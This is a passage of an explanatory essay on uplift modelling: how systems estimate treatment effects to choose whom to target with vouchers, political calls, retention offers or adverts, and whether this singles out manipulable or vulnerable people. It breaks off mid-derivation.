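# Targeting People by Estimated Treatment Effect: Does It Single Out the Most Manipulable?

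## What it means to target people by treatment effect

Targeting by treatment effect means choosing whom to contact by how much the contact would change what they do. Marketers call this uplift modelling. Political campaigns have used it to find voters they can win over, and online platforms use it to decide who gets a discount. The older approach is to contact whoever is most likely to act, whether or not the contact would change what they do.

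Suppose an online shop emails Ruth and Omar the same voucher for 20% off a pair of running shoes. Ruth already has the shoes in her basket and plans to buy them that evening. Omar has looked at them twice and decided he can do without. Both use the voucher to buy the shoes, and the two sales look identical in the shop's records. But the voucher produced only Omar's sale, since Ruth would have bought the shoes anyway at full price. Stochastic Solutions, a consultancy that specialises in uplift modelling, points out that a sender pays twice when it gives an incentive to someone like Ruth, once for the contact and again for the discount.

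Propensity targeting chooses people by how likely they are to act, whether or not the treatment changes that. (A treatment, in the language of experiments, is any intervention a system can choose to apply to a person: an advert, a voucher, a reminder, a chatbot's reply.) A propensity model built on past voucher campaigns would rank Ruth well above Omar, because people like Ruth nearly always buy. Effect targeting would put Omar first. Radcliffe and Surry (2011), in *Real-World Uplift Modelling with Significance-Based Uplift Trees*, write the difference as two formulas. A conventional "response" model estimates

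P(O = 1 | x; T),

the probability that a customer with characteristics x makes the purchase O, given that the customer is in the treated group T. An uplift model estimates

P(O = 1 | x; T) − P(O = 1 | x; C),

where C is a control group, picked at random, that received nothing. The conventional formula has no control group in it, so it cannot tell Ruth from Omar.

The mistake can be expensive. Radcliffe and Surry report that US Bank once promoted a high-value product by post to its existing customers. Mailing all of them made money. Mailing only the 30% whom a response model ranked highest produced almost no extra sales, because those customers would have bought anyway. An uplift model picked a different 30%, and mailing them produced 90% of the extra sales gained by mailing everyone. Radcliffe and Surry developed and sold uplift software, and vendors tend to publish their successes, so the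 size of the gain may not be typical, but the reasoning behind it doesn't depend on the size.

Stochastic Solutions notes that moving someone from a 1% chance of buying to a 2% chance is worth as much as moving someone from 9% to 10%. Effect targeting therefore gives no priority to people who already lean towards the product. It can just as readily select people who would almost certainly not buy if left alone.

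### Two outcomes, one of them never seen

Statisticians describe Ruth and Omar with potential outcomes. Y(1) is what a person does with the treatment, and Y(0) is what the same person does without it, where 1 means a purchase and 0 means no purchase. The treatment effect is Y(1) − Y(0). Ruth buys either way, so her effect is 1 − 1 = 0. Omar buys only with the treatment, so his effect is 1 − 0 = 1.

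Only the inventor of the story can know this. Once the shop has emailed Omar, it can observe his Y(1) but never his Y(0). Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference: nobody can observe both outcomes on the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect on that unit. In one of his examples, a fourth grader spends a year on a new arithmetic programme, and there is no way to get the test score that the same child would have earned from the standard lessons. Flicking a light switch on and off lets us compare both outcomes only if we assume that the room stays the same between flicks. That is a poor assumption about shoppers, since Omar will already own the shoes if the shop waits until next month to see what he does without a voucher.

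The statistical way round the problem gives up on the individual and asks about averages. The average of a difference equals the difference of the averages:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)].

The two terms on the right can come from different people. If the shop sends vouchers to a random half of its customers, the buying rate in that half estimates E[Y(1)] and the rate in the other half estimates E[Y(0)]. Doing the same among people who share the observed characteristics x gives the conditional average treatment effect,

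τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x].

Systems estimate τ(x) in place of the individual effect, which can't be observed. Suppose that among customers who, like Omar, viewed the shoes twice and left, 30 in 100 buy with the voucher and 20 in 100 buy without it. Then τ(x) for that group is 0.10. A targeting policy is a rule that maps characteristics to a treatment or to none, for instance "send the voucher wherever τ(x) is above 0.05". Estimating τ(x) from hundreds of characteristics at once takes special methods, but the quantity being estimated is still the difference in average outcomes with and without the treatment.

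### Four kinds of customer

With two possible outcomes there are only four ways a person can respond, and uplift modellers have a name for each.

| Response type | Without treatment, Y(0) | With treatment, Y(1) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure thing | acts | acts | 0 |
| Lost cause | does not act | does not act | 0 |
| Persuadable | does not act | acts | +1 |
| Do-not-disturb (or sleeping dog) | acts | does not act | −1 |

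Ruth is a sure thing and Omar is a persuadable. Someone who goes to the dentist only after a reminder is also a persuadable, so the label doesn't imply weakness.

Neither an uplift model nor the experiment behind it can sort people into these four boxes. In the earlier group, 30 in 100 buy with the voucher and 20 in 100 buy without it. That group might contain 10 persuadables, 20 sure things and 70 lost causes, or it might contain 30 persuadables, 20 do-not-disturbs, 50 lost causes and no sure things. Both mixtures produce the same sales figures. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, worked out how large this uncertainty is. Do-not-disturbs buy without the voucher and decline with it, so they cannot outnumber the 20 who buy without it or the 70 who decline with it. Any number from 0 to 20 therefore fits the data. Kallus proves that even unlimited data cannot determine the number, unless in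 nearly every group everyone behaves the same way under one of the two conditions. Observing more characteristics narrows the range, because it splits people into smaller groups.

So a list of "persuadables" is a list of people who belong to groups that buy more, on average, when treated. Some of them would have bought anyway, and some will never buy. This matters for any complaint that a system has picked out a particular person as easy to influence, because the system selects people who resemble others whose behavior shifted.

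Do-not-disturbs are a practical problem in customer retention, where companies contact people who seem likely to cancel. Radcliffe and Surry describe a mobile operator whose retention campaign raised the share of customers leaving from 9% to 10%. Restricting the campaign to the 30% of customers whom an uplift model favoured brought the figure below 8% and cut spending by 70%. Stochastic Solutions' *Identifying who can be saved and who will be driven away* suggests that such campaigns backfire because lethargy is often the main thing keeping a dissatisfied customer, and a call from the company can turn that dissatisfaction into a decision to leave. The more profitable policy is then not to contact these customers, who keep paying for a service they don't much like.

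That example shows whose interests Y measures. In Kallus's paper, an outcome of 1 is better for the person, such as finding work after a job programme, so an effect of −1 means the programme harmed them. In marketing, an outcome of 1 is whatever the sender wants. A phone customer who cancels because of a clumsy retention call has an effect of −1 but may be better off for cancelling. A persuadable customer has an effect of +1 but may later regret the purchase. τ(x) doesn't measure whether customers end up better or worse off unless Y includes their welfare.

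### Where the practice came from

Radcliffe and Surry date their interest to around 1996, when they were consulting and writing software for marketers. By then, companies accepted that they should judge a mailing against a random control group, but they still chose recipients with models that ignored the control group. In 1999 Radcliffe and Surry outlined an alternative, which they called differential response modelling. Others reached similar ideas independently under other names. A group at Microsoft Research worked on mail promotions for services such as MSN, and Victor Lo developed "true lift" modelling while working in direct marketing at Fidelity Investments. Commercial sales began around 2000, according to REF's *Uplift modelling for improved customer targeting*, a case study that the University of Edinburgh and Heriot-Watt University submitted to Britain's national assessment of research.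 It lists US Bank, T-Mobile Austria and the Norwegian phone company Telenor among the customers.

Political campaigns came to the method through separate experiments. In 1998 the Yale professors Alan Gerber and Donald Green randomly assigned voters in New Haven to get a non-partisan election reminder by post, by phone or in person, in what MIT Technology Review calls the first randomized controlled trial in modern political science. Such trials at first measured average effects, mostly on turnout, and campaigns later began to model who responded. Nickerson and Rogers (2014), in *Political Campaigns and Big Data*, describe three scores that an American campaign may attach to each voter: a behaviour score for how likely the person is to vote or donate, a support score for which side the person prefers, and a responsiveness score for how the person will react to contact. The first two are propensities,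 while the responsiveness score estimates τ(x). Campaigns use it to seek out voters who respond well and to avoid those who look likely to respond badly.

Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign built such a score on a large scale. Nickerson (2025), who was the campaign's director of experiments, describes the work in *Persuasion and Persistence*. The campaign matched registered voters in 19 states into pairs and randomly put one of each pair on a list for a persuasive call from a volunteer. Volunteers tried about 350,000 numbers. A few days later, a survey firm that did not know about the experiment interviewed 18,554 people from both groups. Among those who named a candidate, 48% of the people on the call list backed Obama, compared with 46% of the others. Analysts then looked for traits that went with a larger shift and turned them into a persuasion score, which Nickerson calls "the backbone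 of TV, digital, and field targeting".

Two details of that episode bear on everything that follows. To check the score, the campaign looked at whether high scorers were more likely to call themselves undecided in its tracking polls, and they were. That is a reassuring picture of a persuadable: someone who has not yet made up their mind. The other detail is less comfortable. The experiment measured the effect of a volunteer's phone call, and the campaign used the resulting score to place television adverts. A treatment effect belongs to a particular treatment, and a voter who warms to a neighbour on the phone need not warm to a commercial. (The campaign's large mail programmes did run experiments of their own.)

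The method has since become common in e-commerce. *Uplift Modeling* (Moraes, Proença and colleagues, 2023), a tutorial by staff of the travel site Booking.com, lists Facebook, Amazon, Criteo, Uber and Booking.com itself as companies that have applied it. The data come from A/B tests, in which a site shows two versions of a page or an offer to random halves of its visitors. Large sites run these tests anyway, so they already have the data to estimate τ(x).

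### Choosing the person and choosing the message

A sender can use effect estimates for selection, which is choosing whom to contact, and for tailoring, which is choosing which message each person gets. The shop selects when it emails Omar and skips Ruth. It tailors when it sends Omar a discount and tells his sister, who cares more about running out of time than about money, that stock is low. "Microtargeting" covers either practice when the sender relies on personal data about individuals or small groups.

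The mathematics barely changes when there are several possible messages. Each message k has its own effect, τₖ(x) = E[Y(k) − Y(0) | X = x]. Selection means checking whether any of these effects is large enough to be worth the cost, and tailoring means picking the k with the largest effect. Zhao, Fang and Simchi-Levi, in *Uplift Modeling with Multiple Treatments and General Response Types*, treat uplift modelling in general as this problem of fitting the treatment to the person. The Obama phone experiment was almost entirely selection. It used one script, and any personal touch came from volunteers, who could tick the talking points they themselves believed in most.

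Selecting whom to target and tailoring what they see carry different ethical risks. Selection can concentrate pressure on susceptible people even when every recipient sees the same unremarkable advert. When messages are tailored, everyone can be included and each person can still be shown the appeal they are least able to resist. A chatbot is already talking to its user, so it has little selecting to do and can influence them mainly through its replies.

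### Persuasion, manipulation, vulnerability

We still need to distinguish objectionable influence from other kinds. *Manipulation* (Todd, 2013), an encyclopedia entry, distinguishes manipulation from other ways of influencing behaviour, including rational persuasion and coercion. Rational persuasion gives people reasons they can assess, and coercion leaves them no acceptable alternative. Manipulation is harder to define. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) starts from the idea that manipulation gets people to do something they were not initially inclined to do. That description fits every persuadable, including the one at the dentist, so a definition of manipulation must also specify how the influence works.

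A workable definition is that manipulation influences people by bypassing their reasoning or exploiting a weakness in it, instead of giving them reasons they could assess. Vulnerability is then a condition that makes someone easier to manipulate, such as addiction, confusion, distress or a shortage of money before payday. Addiction often lasts, but distress or a shortage of money can pass within days, so the vulnerable are not a fixed group of people.

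Suppose Omar thought the shoes were worth £80 and not £100. The voucher brings the price down to £80, which gives him a reason to buy, and he does. Suppose instead that he is awake at three in the morning after losing his job, and the email carries a countdown clock that resets whenever it reaches zero. He buys then too. In both cases Y(0) = 0 and Y(1) = 1, so the treatment effect is 1, and the shop's database doesn't record which case occurred.

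Philosophers disagree about what else manipulation requires. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. They think it can cost people money but that the deeper harm is to their autonomy. Their definition fits the resetting clock well but is harder to apply to influence that happens openly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised by Robert Noggle in March 2026) opens with an example in which Irving has failed to give Tonya good reasons to do what he wants. He might charm her or make her feel guilty, and she could notice either. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues on similar grounds that manipulation is sometimes overt.

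The harder dispute for automated systems is whether manipulation requires an intention. Irving wants something and picks his tactics to get it. If manipulation requires an intention like his, a model that ranks customers by τ(x) manipulates no one, although the people who deploy it might. Klenk instead locates the fault in a lack of concern for the other person's reasons. He first called this carelessness, then changed the term to indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation* because "careless" suggested a lazy manipulator, and many are cunning. On the indifference view, influence is manipulative when the aim of revealing reasons does not explain why the influencer chose it. One of his examples is people who share fake news to show which group they belong to, without caring whether it is true.

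An uplift model fits the indifference view closely, because it selects a message for raising Y, whether or not the message informs anybody. But the same is true when the selected message is an honest price cut, so under this view the fair voucher seems to be as manipulative as the resetting clock. A definition based on whether the influence works through a weakness in reasoning separates the two, and it also applies to a system that intends nothing and hides nothing. Applying it requires finding out how the influence works, which effect estimates don't show. Nickerson and Rogers say that the variables in campaign scores often have thin theoretical justification, since campaigns care whether a score predicts and not why. A high τ(x) might mark people who are undecided, people who like a bargain, or people in trouble.

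Some critics expect targeting by treatment effect to single out vulnerable people. Zard (2024), in *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising*, examines the claim that advertising based on people's online behaviour systematically exploits weaknesses in their decision-making, and argues that manipulation is a graver concern than privacy or discrimination. In one case Zard recounts, the American retailer Target built a score to predict which shoppers were pregnant. A system that targets by treatment effect could select people with a particular condition without trying to predict that condition. If distressed people buy more when someone presses them, any traces that distress leaves in the data will raise τ(x), and the people who leave those traces will move up the list. If undecided people or bargain-hunters respond more, they will fill the list instead. The objective rewards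 responsiveness, so whether it also rewards finding vulnerable people depends on whether they respond more than others.

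## How effects are estimated and turned into a contact list

To find out who responds to its voucher, the shop has to run an experiment before it draws up a list. Suppose it has 200,000 customers. It emails the voucher to a random half, leaves the other half alone and counts purchases over the next two weeks. It also keeps data on every customer's past orders, the pages they viewed, the hours when they browse and the phone they use. All of this data has to date from before the email. The shop can't include whether someone opened the email, because the control group didn't receive one.

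The years of records most companies hold on who saw an advert and who bought can greatly overstate the advert's effect when used in place of an experiment. Ad systems steer adverts towards likely buyers, so the people who saw one would have bought more anyway. *Facebook's own tests show standard ad measurement often off by 3x* (Rijo, 2026) reports that machine learning did not correct this bias across 663 experiments. For outcomes early in the path to a purchase, the median lift (the proportional increase over no advertising) was 83% by machine-learning estimates and 29% by randomized comparison.

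### Estimating τ(x)

The simplest estimator is the two-model method. The shop takes the customers who got the voucher and trains a model to predict who buys, which gives μ₁(x), the estimated buying rate with the voucher for people with characteristics x. It trains another model on the control group, which gives μ₀(x), the rate without. Then it runs every customer through both models and subtracts:

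τ̂(x) = μ̂₁(x) − μ̂₀(x).

(The hat marks an estimate.) Much of the method's appeal is that it works with any prediction software. Its weakness is that neither model is fitted to estimate the difference accurately. Suppose buying rates run from 1% to 60% across the shop's customers, while the voucher's effect runs only from 0 to 5 points. An error of 3 points is small for a model that predicts who buys. But if one model is 3 points too high for a customer and the other is 3 points too low, the estimated effect is off by 6 points, more than the whole range of effects the shop wants to rank.

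A causal forest aims at the difference directly. Susan Athey, Niall Keleher and Jann Spiess used one to study reminders to students about financial aid, in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023), and their version works like this:

1. Draw 3,000 random samples from the experimental data.
2. In each sample, grow a tree. The algorithm splits the students on some characteristic, for instance whether they earned more than a certain number of credits, and picks splits that make the estimated effects in the resulting groups as different as possible. It keeps splitting until the groups would become too small.
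3. To estimate the effect for a student with characteristics x, count how often each student in the experiment lands in the same final group as x across the 3,000 trees. These counts become weights, wᵢ(x), so the students who count most are those who resemble x in the ways that matter for the effect.
4. Take the weighted average outcome of the treated students and subtract the weighted average outcome of the controls.

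As a formula, step 4 is

τ̂(x) = Σ_treated wᵢ(x)Yᵢ / Σ_treated wᵢ(x) − Σ_control wᵢ(x)Yᵢ / Σ_control wᵢ(x).

A further rule, which statisticians call honesty, excludes a student's own outcome from the calculation of that student's weight. Without it, the trees would split wherever a few lucky outcomes clustered, and that luck would appear as an effect in the estimates.

The analyst doesn't specify which characteristics the forest should split on. If people who browse at three in the morning respond to the shop's email more than others do, the trees will tend to split on browsing hours, and the analyst may never ask why.

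Another approach fits a single model with the treatment as one more input, then compares its predictions with the treatment switched on and off. When effects are small, such a model may barely use that input. Analysts can also transform the outcome. If a random half of customers got the voucher, they replace each outcome Y with 2Y for people who got it and −2Y for people who didn't. The average of this new variable among people with characteristics x equals τ(x), so an ordinary prediction model can estimate it, though the new variable is very noisy. The X-learner uses the control-group model to predict what each treated customer would have done without the voucher, does the reverse for the controls, and then models the resulting estimates of individual effects. Doubly robust learners start from the two-model estimate and correct it using the errors each model made on real outcomes.

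### From scores to a list

The shop now has an estimated effect for every customer and has to decide how far down the ranking to go. For a plain email the rule is short. Contact the customer if the profit on a sale, m, times the effect is more than the cost of contact, c:

m · τ(x) > c.

With a voucher, the shop also gives up the discount on every sale, including those to sure things. If the discount is d and the buying rate with the voucher is P₁(x), the rule becomes

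m · τ(x) > c + d · P₁(x).

In the earlier group, 20 in 100 people buy without the voucher and 30 in 100 buy with it. If the voucher takes £20 off £100 shoes, the right-hand side is at least 0.30 × £20 = £6 per person, and the left-hand side is 0.10 × m. The voucher raises sales by half, but it loses money unless the shop makes more than £60 on each full-price pair.

By the same sum, a countdown clock that also produced ten extra sales per hundred would be profitable at any positive margin because, unlike a price cut, it costs the shop nothing when a sure thing buys. A seller who picks treatments by short-run profit therefore has a reason to prefer pressure to price cuts. That reason weakens if pressured customers return the shoes or stop coming back, provided the shop measures outcomes for long enough to notice.

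Often the budget runs out before the shop reaches the cost threshold. With one treatment, the shop sorts customers by expected gain per pound spent and works down the list until the money is gone. With several possible promotions, each customer should get at most one, and the best promotion for a customer may cost too much to be worth it overall. This is the multiple-choice knapsack problem, in which you fill a bag of fixed size with the most valuable items, taking no more than one from each pile. *E-Commerce Promotions Personalization via Online Multiple-Choice Knapsack with Uplift Modeling* (2021) applies it at Booking.com, where customers arrive one at a time and the site must decide on each before it has seen the rest. An uplift model estimates each promotion's effect on the customer, and an optimizer then chooses among the promotions within the budget. The study tested this method in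 a large experiment with real promotions on the site.

An earlier Booking.com method, in *Free Lunch! Retrospective Uplift Modeling for Dynamic Promotions Recommendation within ROI Constraints* (2020), sets a required return on investment instead of a fixed budget. It learns only from data on people who bought. Suppose the site offered a free breakfast to a random half of visitors, and 60% of the buyers with characteristics x had received the offer. Then the offer multiplied the buying rate among visitors with characteristics x by 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. This is the ratio of the buying rates with and without the offer, not the difference between them, but it is enough to work out what share of the breakfasts went to people who would have booked without one.

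### Checking the ranking

Analysts check estimated effects on groups of customers, because no one can observe what a single customer would do both with and without treatment. They set aside some of the people in the experiment before fitting any model, rank them by estimated effect, and compare treated with untreated people among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. Plotting the extra sales against the share of people contacted gives an uplift curve, also called a Qini curve.

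Suppose the shop holds back 10,000 customers, half of them treated. If 1,750 of the 5,000 treated customers buy and 1,250 of the 5,000 controls do, the treatment produces 500 extra sales. In the 30% whom the model ranks highest, 600 of 1,500 treated customers buy, against 375 of 1,500 controls, for 225 extra sales. Contacting the top 30% would therefore bring in 45% of the extra sales, compared with 30% for a random 30% of customers. Random choice at every budget traces a straight diagonal line, and the area between the model's curve and this diagonal is a common measure of how good the ranking is. If the curve peaks before the right-hand edge and then falls, the customers at the bottom of the ranking are, on average, less likely to buy if treated.

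Held-back data are essential because a flexible model can overfit to who happened to buy in its training data, which makes its curve on those data look good. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* splits the sample into ten parts and ranks the students in each part with a forest fitted only on the other nine, so each student is a test case once.

A good curve shows that the people at the top of the list really do change their behaviour more, but not why they do.

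### Customers most likely to leave

Phone companies and other subscription businesses have long predicted which customers are most likely to cancel and offered them something to stay. Ascarza (2018) questions this practice in *Retention Futility*. The American Marketing Association (2019), in a statement on an award for the paper, describes it as comparing "risk", the probability that a customer will defect, with "lift", the probability that a retention effort will succeed. Using field data from a wireless company, Ascarza argues that companies should target by lift and that the customers at highest risk may be poor targets.

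The customers most likely to leave can differ from those an offer is most likely to keep. Suppose 40% of a company's unhappiest customers will leave if it does nothing, and 39% will leave if it offers them a free month. Among its mildly restless customers, 12% will leave without the offer and 7% with it. A thousand offers would keep 10 customers in the unhappy group and 50 in the restless group. A company that used a risk model to choose whom to contact would spend its whole budget on the unhappy group, because the model doesn't estimate the offer's effect.

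Contact can also make customers more likely to leave. In an earlier field experiment, Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher studied a company that encouraged customers to move to a pricing plan that suited them better. About 6% of the control group left, compared with 10% of the customers who got the recommendation. The campaign failed for the company, but a customer who was prompted to look at the bill and then found a cheaper provider may have benefited.

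Keeping a customer who spends £80 a month is worth more than keeping one who spends £8, so the next refinement is to rank by money. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* trains its model on the profit at stake, so that errors about valuable customers count for more than errors about less valuable ones. It ranks people by how the offer affects both whether they leave and how much they later pay, minus the offer's cost, and also works out how many to contact. If two customers are equally easy to sway, the one who spends more ranks higher. In two field experiments, this approach made more profit than competing models.

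### Students least likely to apply

American students must renew their application for federal financial aid every year, and many miss the early deadline that gives them the best chance of a grant. Athey, Keleher and Spiess analysed a field experiment with over 53,000 college students, some of whom were randomly assigned to receive reminders. In 2017 the reminders raised the share who met the deadline by 6.4 percentage points, from a base of about 37%. In 2018 the gain was 12.1 points.

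A college that can remind only half its students might reasonably choose the half least likely to file on their own, since they have the most room to improve and look the neediest. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* compared that rule with others using the 2017 data on 22,192 students.

| How to choose half of the students | Share of the full gain achieved |
|---|---|
| At random | 50% |
| Lowest predicted chance of filing without a reminder | under a third |
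| Highest effect according to the causal forest | 68% (95% interval 60–77%) |
| Highest effect according to a simple model built on the predicted chance of filing | 75% (95% interval 67–84%) |

Targeting the half of students least likely to file did considerably worse than choosing students at random. Since the two halves together make up the whole gain, the half more likely to file must have supplied over two-thirds of it. The best targets were students with an intermediate likelihood of filing.

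The simple model in the last row shows why this might happen. It assumes that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds of filing by the same amount:

log-odds of filing = α(x) + β · T,

where α(x) depends on the student, T is 1 with a reminder and 0 without, and β is the same for everybody. Suppose the reminder multiplies the odds by 1.5. A student with a 5% chance of filing goes up to 7.3%, a gain of 2.3 points. A student with a 45% chance goes up to 55.1%, a gain of about 10 points. A student at 95% gains only 1.6 points, having almost nowhere left to go. A weak push tips the people who are near the edge.

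This two-number model did at least as well as a forest of 3,000 trees, which suggests that effects are hard to estimate, though the intervals overlap, so its lead isn't secure. A student's likelihood of filing is easy to predict, and in this experiment it carried much of the information about who would respond. In simulations, the forest did better only when effects varied a great deal from student to student, and halving the sample made it harder for the forest to come out ahead.

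Students who had dropped out by the time the reminders went out responded less than those still enrolled. Sorting students by enrolment alone separated strong from weak responders about as well as the forest's scores did. The forest's scores also depended heavily on age, grades, and credits attempted and earned.

In this case, effect targeting favoured students who were still enrolled and fairly likely to file anyway, and it would have passed over many of those in the most trouble. This counts against the claim that ranking by effect must put the worst-off at the top. But the treatment was a mild reminder to do something useful, and a treatment that works on desperation could have its largest effects on different people.

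### What the data cannot reveal

As the earlier voucher example showed, even a perfect experiment with a huge sample cannot show how many people of each response type a group contains. Suppose 30% of a group act without the treatment and 50% act with it. Persuadables must then exceed do-not-disturbs by 20 percentage points, but do-not-disturbs could make up anywhere from 0% to 30% of the group, and persuadables anywhere from 20% to 50%.

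In general, if P₀ and P₁ are the two rates, the share of persuadables lies between

max(0, P₁ − P₀) and min(P₁, 1 − P₀).

| | No do-not-disturbs | As many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Persuadables | 20% | 50% |
| Sure things | 30% | 0% |
| Lost causes | 50% | 20% |
| Do-not-disturbs | 0% | 30% |

Both columns fit the experiment's results exactly, and so does every split between them. Someone in this group who got the message and bought might later complain that the message made them do it. Half the group buys when treated, and between 20% and 50% of the group are persuadables, so the chance that the complaint is right is between 40% and 100%.

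Knowing more about people sometimes narrows the range of possible values for the persuadable share. Suppose that in one half of the group, nobody acts untreated and 40% act treated, so exactly 40% are persuadable. In the other half, the rate is 60% with or without treatment. This half could be all sure things and lost causes, or it could contain up to 40% persuadables and as many do-not-disturbs. Averaging the halves narrows the range for the persuadable share of the whole group from 20–50% to 20–40%.

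The group in the second half of that example has a τ(x) of zero, so an effect-targeting system would not contact it. But the message might persuade 4 in 10 of its members to buy and drive another 4 in 10 away. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use effect scores to find manipulable people, because a low score describes the group's average effect and doesn't guarantee that its members are hard to move.

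Analysts usually avoid the problem by assuming that the treatment never puts anyone off, which is often sensible. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* found no group of students with a negative effect and concluded that reminders were unlikely to have dissuaded anyone from filing. The data show only that no group was dissuaded on balance. The conclusion is still believable, because it is hard to imagine a student who would apply for aid if left alone but not if reminded. The assumption is much less plausible for a pushy sales call. The assumption also matters for fairness tests that compare people of the same response type.

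### How precise the estimates are

Everything above assumes unlimited data. Estimates from real samples are also noisy, and the amount of noise depends heavily on the size of the effect.

Take the same rates, 30% and 50%, with 500 people in each arm of the experiment. The standard error, which measures how far chance alone typically throws off the estimate, is

√(0.30 × 0.70/500 + 0.50 × 0.50/500) ≈ 0.030,

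or 3 points. The 20-point effect is about 6.6 standard errors, so it could hardly be an accident, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 14 to 26 points.

Most adverts do far less than that. To detect a 2-point effect when about half of people act anyway, with the usual 5% significance test and an 80% chance of success, the experiment needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.25)/0.02² ≈ 9,800

people in each arm. And this only establishes that the treatment has some effect. Targeting depends on differences between effects, which are harder to measure. To detect that the effect is 2 points larger in one half of the customers than in the other takes about 78,000 people in total, against about 20,000 for the simple effect.

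Effects on small groups are even harder to detect. If 2% of the shop's 200,000 customers have just lost their jobs, the experiment has 2,000 of them in each arm. With about half of them buying anyway, it could reliably detect an effect on them only if the effect was about 4.4 percentage points or more, and only if the shop knew who they were. In practice, the shop has to look for signs of unemployment in browsing and orders. A mid-sized retailer would therefore struggle to pick out a small group of people in distress unless they responded far more strongly than others, though a platform that can pool thousands of experiments is much better placed to do so.

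Noise also makes the top of the list look better than it is, because selecting the highest estimates favors large errors as well as large effects. If 100 groups of customers all have a true effect of 5 points, and each group's estimate has a standard error of 3 points, the ten highest estimates will average about 10 points by chance. When the shop contacts those groups, the effect will still average 5 points.

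When true effects do differ, part of the apparent advantage is real. If true effects and errors both follow bell curves, the best guess at a group's true effect is

average effect + k × (estimate − average effect), with k = V_true/(V_true + V_noise),

where V_true is the variance of the true effects across groups and V_noise is the variance of the errors. With an average of 5 points, true effects that typically vary by 2 points and errors of 3 points, k is 4/13, or about 0.31. An estimate of 12 points then suggests a true effect of only about 7.

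The student experiment shows the same pattern in real data. Athey, Keleher and Spiess checked how much of the predicted variation in effects appeared among students who weren't used to train the forest. A perfectly calibrated forest would score 1 and a worthless one 0. The forest scored between 0.55 and 0.79, depending on the year and the data, so a predicted gap of 10 points between two groups of students corresponded to a real gap of perhaps 6 to 8. Sorting students into quarters by predicted effect didn't always put the quarters in the right order, although the lowest-ranked students did respond less. A ranking can be useful even when the predicted effects are wrong, but anyone who takes the top scores at face value will overestimate how easily those people can be swayed.

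### How widely companies use it now

Much of what companies call "incrementality" is measurement. John Chen, who manages Google's ads measurement products, recommends incrementality studies for correcting a company's other models and judging more confidently which campaigns work. H&M runs experiments on Facebook and Instagram and feeds the results into the models that divide its advertising budget between channels and regions, according to Meta's *Building a suite of truth* (2026). Neither use requires scoring individuals. Booking.com's promotion systems go further by determining which customer gets which offer.

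Meta has brought effect targeting to ordinary advertisers. Its "incremental attribution" setting changes who sees an ad as well as how Meta counts the results. According to Meta's help text, quoted by Social Media Today, the setting optimizes delivery "using models that predict whether a conversion is caused by an ad". A conversion is whatever action the advertiser wants, usually a purchase. Meta trains these models on data from Conversion Lift, its tool for randomized advertising experiments, and describes the aim as finding conversions that would not have happened without the ad. Uplift modelling calls the people who convert only if they see the ad "persuadables". Meta explains little about how the models work, including which characteristics they use.

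Meta announced in June 2025 that the setting was available worldwide. Advertisers can switch it on without having run an experiment of their own, as PPC Land reported. For those advertisers, the models must rely on what they learned from other companies' adverts, even though a treatment effect is specific to a particular treatment. There is some evidence that this can work. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Ad experiments can help predict which campaigns drive additional sales* that Brett Gordon, Robert Moakler and Florian Zettelmeyer analysed 2,226 Meta advertising experiments and found that the results of some could help predict the extra conversions from other campaigns. However, they predicted results for whole campaigns, and predicting which people an untested advert will influence is harder.

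Meta reports an average improvement of 46% for advertisers who used the setting, based on 37 experiments by 30 advertisers between July and October 2024. Meta counted only experiments that had detected a statistically significant effect in at least one arm. Leaving out the others may inflate the average, just as the highest estimates in a ranking tend to be too high. Laura Geller, a make-up brand that Meta showcases, got 3.3 times the incremental return on its advertising that it got with its usual click-based setting, and has since switched nearly all its campaigns.

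On Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), finance chief Susan Li gave a lower figure, saying the latest model was producing 24% more incremental conversions than the standard setting. She added that the product had reached a multi-billion-dollar annual run-rate seven months after launch. Even if the gains are smaller than Meta reports, advertisers are spending heavily through a system that chooses people by estimated effect.

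Li also said that Facebook has been redistributing adverts across users and sessions, showing them when a person is "more interested in seeing an ad". In the second half of 2025, this brought in nearly four times as much extra revenue as showing more adverts did. Choosing when to show an advert is also a form of selection, and it matters here because distress and money trouble come and go, so a person may respond at one time to an advert they would ignore at another.

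The advertiser chooses the outcome that Meta's models learn to raise. Product Madness, another success story in Meta's paper, makes free-to-play casino games and ran ten lift experiments every quarter across its titles. It used the results to correct its sales reporting, and Meta doesn't describe it as choosing players by estimated effect. If a company like that switched to incremental delivery, its adverts would go to the people whose spending on casino games the adverts raise the most.

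## When the most responsive people are the most manipulable

The people whose spending on casino games an advert raises most might be mainly bored commuters or mainly people with a gambling problem. Which of these is true depends on why people respond. A small model helps to separate the reasons. It extends the one from the student-aid study, in which a reminder shifted every student's log-odds of filing by the same amount, by letting the shift differ from person to person:

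P(act) = Λ(b + a · s), where Λ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here b is the person's prior inclination to act, a is 1 if the person gets the message and 0 if not, and s is the shift the message causes. The logistic function Λ turns any number into a probability, so that −3 becomes about 5%, 0 becomes 50% and +3 becomes about 95%.

The treatment effect is Λ(b + s) − Λ(b). Write p for Λ(b), the person's chance of acting without the message. The slope of Λ at that point is p(1 − p), so for a small shift

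τ ≈ s · p(1 − p).

The second factor is 0.25 for someone at 50% and only 0.0475 for someone at 5% or 95%. A person's treatment effect can therefore be large because they are close to indifferent, like the students in the middle, or because their s is large.

Being close to indifferent is usually harmless, as with a shopper who can't decide about a pair of shoes. But b measures only the balance of a person's inclinations. Someone six weeks into giving up gambling may also be at 50%, because a strong craving and a strong resolve cancel out.

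### Splitting the shift

Now split the shift into two parts, s = r + v. The part r comes from reasons the person would endorse on reflection, such as a lower price or a deadline they had forgotten. The part v comes from an exploited weakness. For Omar, v was zero when a fair discount persuaded him and nearly everything when the resetting clock did. The effect is then roughly

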